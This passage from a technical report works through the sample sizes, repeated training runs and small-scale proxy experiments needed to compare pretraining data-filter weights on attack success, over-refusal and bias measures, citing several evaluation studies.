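The developer should repeat all these tests after fine-tuning each model on harmless data. A weight that looks best only before fine-tuning may lose its advantage once customers adapt the model. All the models need the same fine-tuning data, because different harmless datasets can have different effects. Fraser and colleagues found that models became much more harmful after training on harmless answers written by people than after training on a model's own answers to the same questions.

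### How many prompts

In *Safety Pretraining*, the attack success rate was 38.8% with all the text and 43.8% with only the safest pages. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives formulas for judging whether such a gap could be chance. If two models have success rates p₁ and p₂ on n independent prompts each, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

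A test at the 5% level calls a difference real if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To pass that test 80% of the time, the true difference has to be 0.84 standard errors larger still, or 2.8 in all. Solving for n gives

n = 2.8² × (0.388 × 0.612 + 0.438 × 0.562) / 0.05² ≈ 1,520

A standard correction for using whole numbers of prompts raises the required number to about 1,560 per model. With 400 prompts per model, the test would detect the difference only about 30% of the time.

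Finding that many prompts takes some effort. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, drew on seven public sources and kept 1,240 plain harmful requests, 3,212 disguised ones and 1,774 harmless ones after removing unsuitable prompts. *Safety Pretraining* used 300 harmless requests to test for over-refusal. A sample that size would usually reveal a rise in the refusal rate from 10% to 18%, but would detect a rise from 10% to 13% only about one time in five.

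The developer can use fewer prompts by giving every model the same ones and analysing the differences prompt by prompt. If the two models' results have a correlation of 0.5, about 760 prompts are enough. Sampling several answers to each prompt also helps. In one of Miller's examples, two answers per prompt reduce the variance by a third and four reduce it by half, but sampling more can never reduce it by more than two thirds.

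Other features of the experiment increase the number of prompts needed. Five rewordings of one request are not five independent prompts, because a model that refuses one will often refuse the rest. On one reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one. Making several comparisons also raises the risk of a false alarm. If the developer compares five models with the full-weight one and tests each difference at the 1% level to compensate, the number of prompts needed rises from 1,520 to about 2,260. *evalci* (2026) reanalyses a public comparison of models and finds that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not significant after such a correction.

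### How many training runs

Testing with more prompts measures one model more precisely, but it doesn't show how much another model trained the same way would differ. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned models five times on the same harmless data, changing only the random seed. In the most extreme case, the model fulfilled 73% of harmful requests with one seed and 82% with another. That gap is larger than the five-point difference in *Safety Pretraining*.

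Pretraining adds more variation. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025), a project led by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), trained models on 25 corpora with three seeds each. For some corpora, the scores of models with one billion parameters had a standard deviation between seeds as high as two percentage points on most tasks. Chang and colleagues gave those models identical safety training, using two seeds for each model, and measured how often they answered disguised harmful requests. The corpus accounted for 49% of the variance between models, the pretraining run for 32% and the post-training seed for 19%. These shares are uncertain, with a 95% interval of 12% to 70% for the corpus. The 25 corpora differed far more than the six in the design above, so chance would probably account for more than half of the variance in that design.

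The shares also suggest how to use limited compute. With one pretraining run and one post-training run per corpus, chance contributes 32 + 19 = 51 units of variance. Post-training the same model three times lowers this to 32 + 19/3, or about 38. Three separate pretraining runs, each post-trained once, lower it to 51/3 = 17. Repeating only the later stages takes less compute but leaves most of the uncertainty. The error bars on attack success in Sam and colleagues' study of timing leave out even more of the uncertainty, because they cover five samplings of each model's answers and no repeated pretraining.

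If attack success varies between runs with a standard deviation of two points, detecting a five-point difference between two weights takes about four runs at each. With a standard deviation of four points, it takes about 11. With three runs at each of the five weights and a standard deviation of two points, fitting a line through all the results raises the chance of detecting a five-point difference between deletion and full weight from about 63% to about 90%. This calculation assumes that the outcome changes linearly with the weight, but a fractional weight is most useful when the change is not linear, and detecting that takes more runs.

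Running each of the six treatments three times makes 18 runs. With models like the largest in DataDecide, these would take about 1.3 × 10²² operations in total, roughly 1/40,000 of the figure Mohri and colleagues cite for frontier pretraining. A large company could easily run them, but many academic groups could not.

Measuring a filter's effects on particular groups also requires repeated runs. *PolyPythias* (2025), a study of fifty pretraining runs, measures gender bias on three tests and reports the median and spread across random seeds. A developer who trains only one model at each downweighting level could mistake variation between seeds for an effect of the filter on women or on speakers of a dialect.

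### Whether small runs predict large ones

Magnusson and colleagues trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to one billion parameters, and tested whether results from the small models predicted which of two corpora was better for the largest. The ranking at 150 million parameters was right for about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing, and took roughly 2% of the computation needed at the largest size. Eight methods that extrapolated from several sizes were no more accurate for the same amount of computation.

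An accuracy of 80% is useful, but small runs comparing five weights would still misrank two of the ten pairs on average. Accuracy could be lower here, because two corpora that differ only in the weight on 5% of their text are much harder to separate than most pairs in DataDecide. The 80% figure also comes from ten multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning, so it may not apply to toxic output or refusal.

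The choice of measure greatly affects how well small models predict which corpus is better. For several tests, including two of programming, Magnusson and colleagues predicted the better corpus more than 80% of the time with 0.01% of the computation. They recorded how much probability the small models gave to the correct answers instead of counting how many they got right. A developer could similarly record the probability that each small model gives to a fixed set of toxic and harmless continuations, which would reveal changes too small to affect the text the model writes. The developer would first need to check that this works, since the same method did not help predict scores on two mathematics tests.

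*Signal and Noise* (2025), a study of 465 models and 30 benchmarks, offers two more ways to improve predictions. One is to average a model's scores over several training checkpoints. The other is to keep only the subsets of a benchmark on which differences between models are large compared with random variation. Some of these subsets predicted better than the full benchmark with fewer than half the questions.

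Small runs can also mislead because of the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, compared a well-known web corpus with a version from which they had removed more duplicates. The original did better at one ordinary learning rate, and the other version did better at a slightly higher one. The reason is visible in a single training step. If g is the gradient of the loss on the training data, g_val the gradient of the loss on the test text, H the curvature of that loss and η the learning rate, the step changes the test loss by about

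−η (g_val · g) + (η²/2) gᵀHg

The first term measures how well the training data matches the test text. The second depends on the curvature and grows faster with η, so it can reverse a ranking.

The proposed remedy is to train the small models with a learning rate at most a thirtieth of the usual one, which makes the second term negligible. Across 23 corpora, this raised the rank correlation between models with 125 million parameters and carefully tuned models with one billion to above 0.95. But the corpora were ranked by loss on general text, and a model trained at such a low rate has probably learned too little to recognise a veiled insult, so the method suits a first check on how much each weight reduces general ability. Tests of recognition and refusal need normally trained models, ideally at two or three learning rates.

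### Why the best weight may change with scale

Even a reliable ranking of small models can be wrong for a large one if the effect of a filter depends on size. Mohri and colleagues, who found that unfiltered text eventually won in their larger models, explain this with a simplified linear model that has to learn k unrelated tasks but has room for only r of them. If σⱼ measures how much task j contributes, in descending order, the lowest possible error is

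Σ (j from r + 1 to k) σⱼ² + noise

If r is at least k, the sum is empty and an additional task does not worsen performance on the others. If r is smaller, each new task either displaces another or goes unlearned. Similarly, a small language model may learn the slang of a hateful forum in place of something useful, while a large one can learn both. Small runs may therefore overstate how much deleting flagged text improves the full-size model's general ability.

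Small test runs can also fail to show what a model loses when text is deleted. Prabhumoye and colleagues' smallest models detected bias barely better than chance whatever their training data, so a comparison at that size could not have shown whether deletion made them worse at recognizing it. The developer should first check that the model trained with the text at full weight performs well above chance, and use a larger model if it does not. Training at two or three sizes is also worthwhile. If the best weight changes steadily as the models grow, as the best quality cut-off did in Reflection AI's trials for Beam, the developer can extrapolate cautiously instead of copying the result from the largest test.

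The developer can also test whether the share or the total amount of flagged text matters by comparing weights of 0.2 and 1 in runs of 20 billion and 100 billion tokens. If the share matters, the lower weight should reduce recognition by about the same amount at both run lengths. If the total amount matters, the reduction should be smaller in the longer runs.

The choice of weight could depend heavily on whether the amount of flagged text determines its effect. In a full run of 20 trillion tokens with the same 5% flagged, a weight of 0.005 leaves 5 billion flagged tokens, the same number as a weight of 1 leaves in the 100-billion-token test. If the amount determines the effect, the developer should expect a weight of 0.005 in the full run to have roughly the same effect as a weight of 1 in the test.
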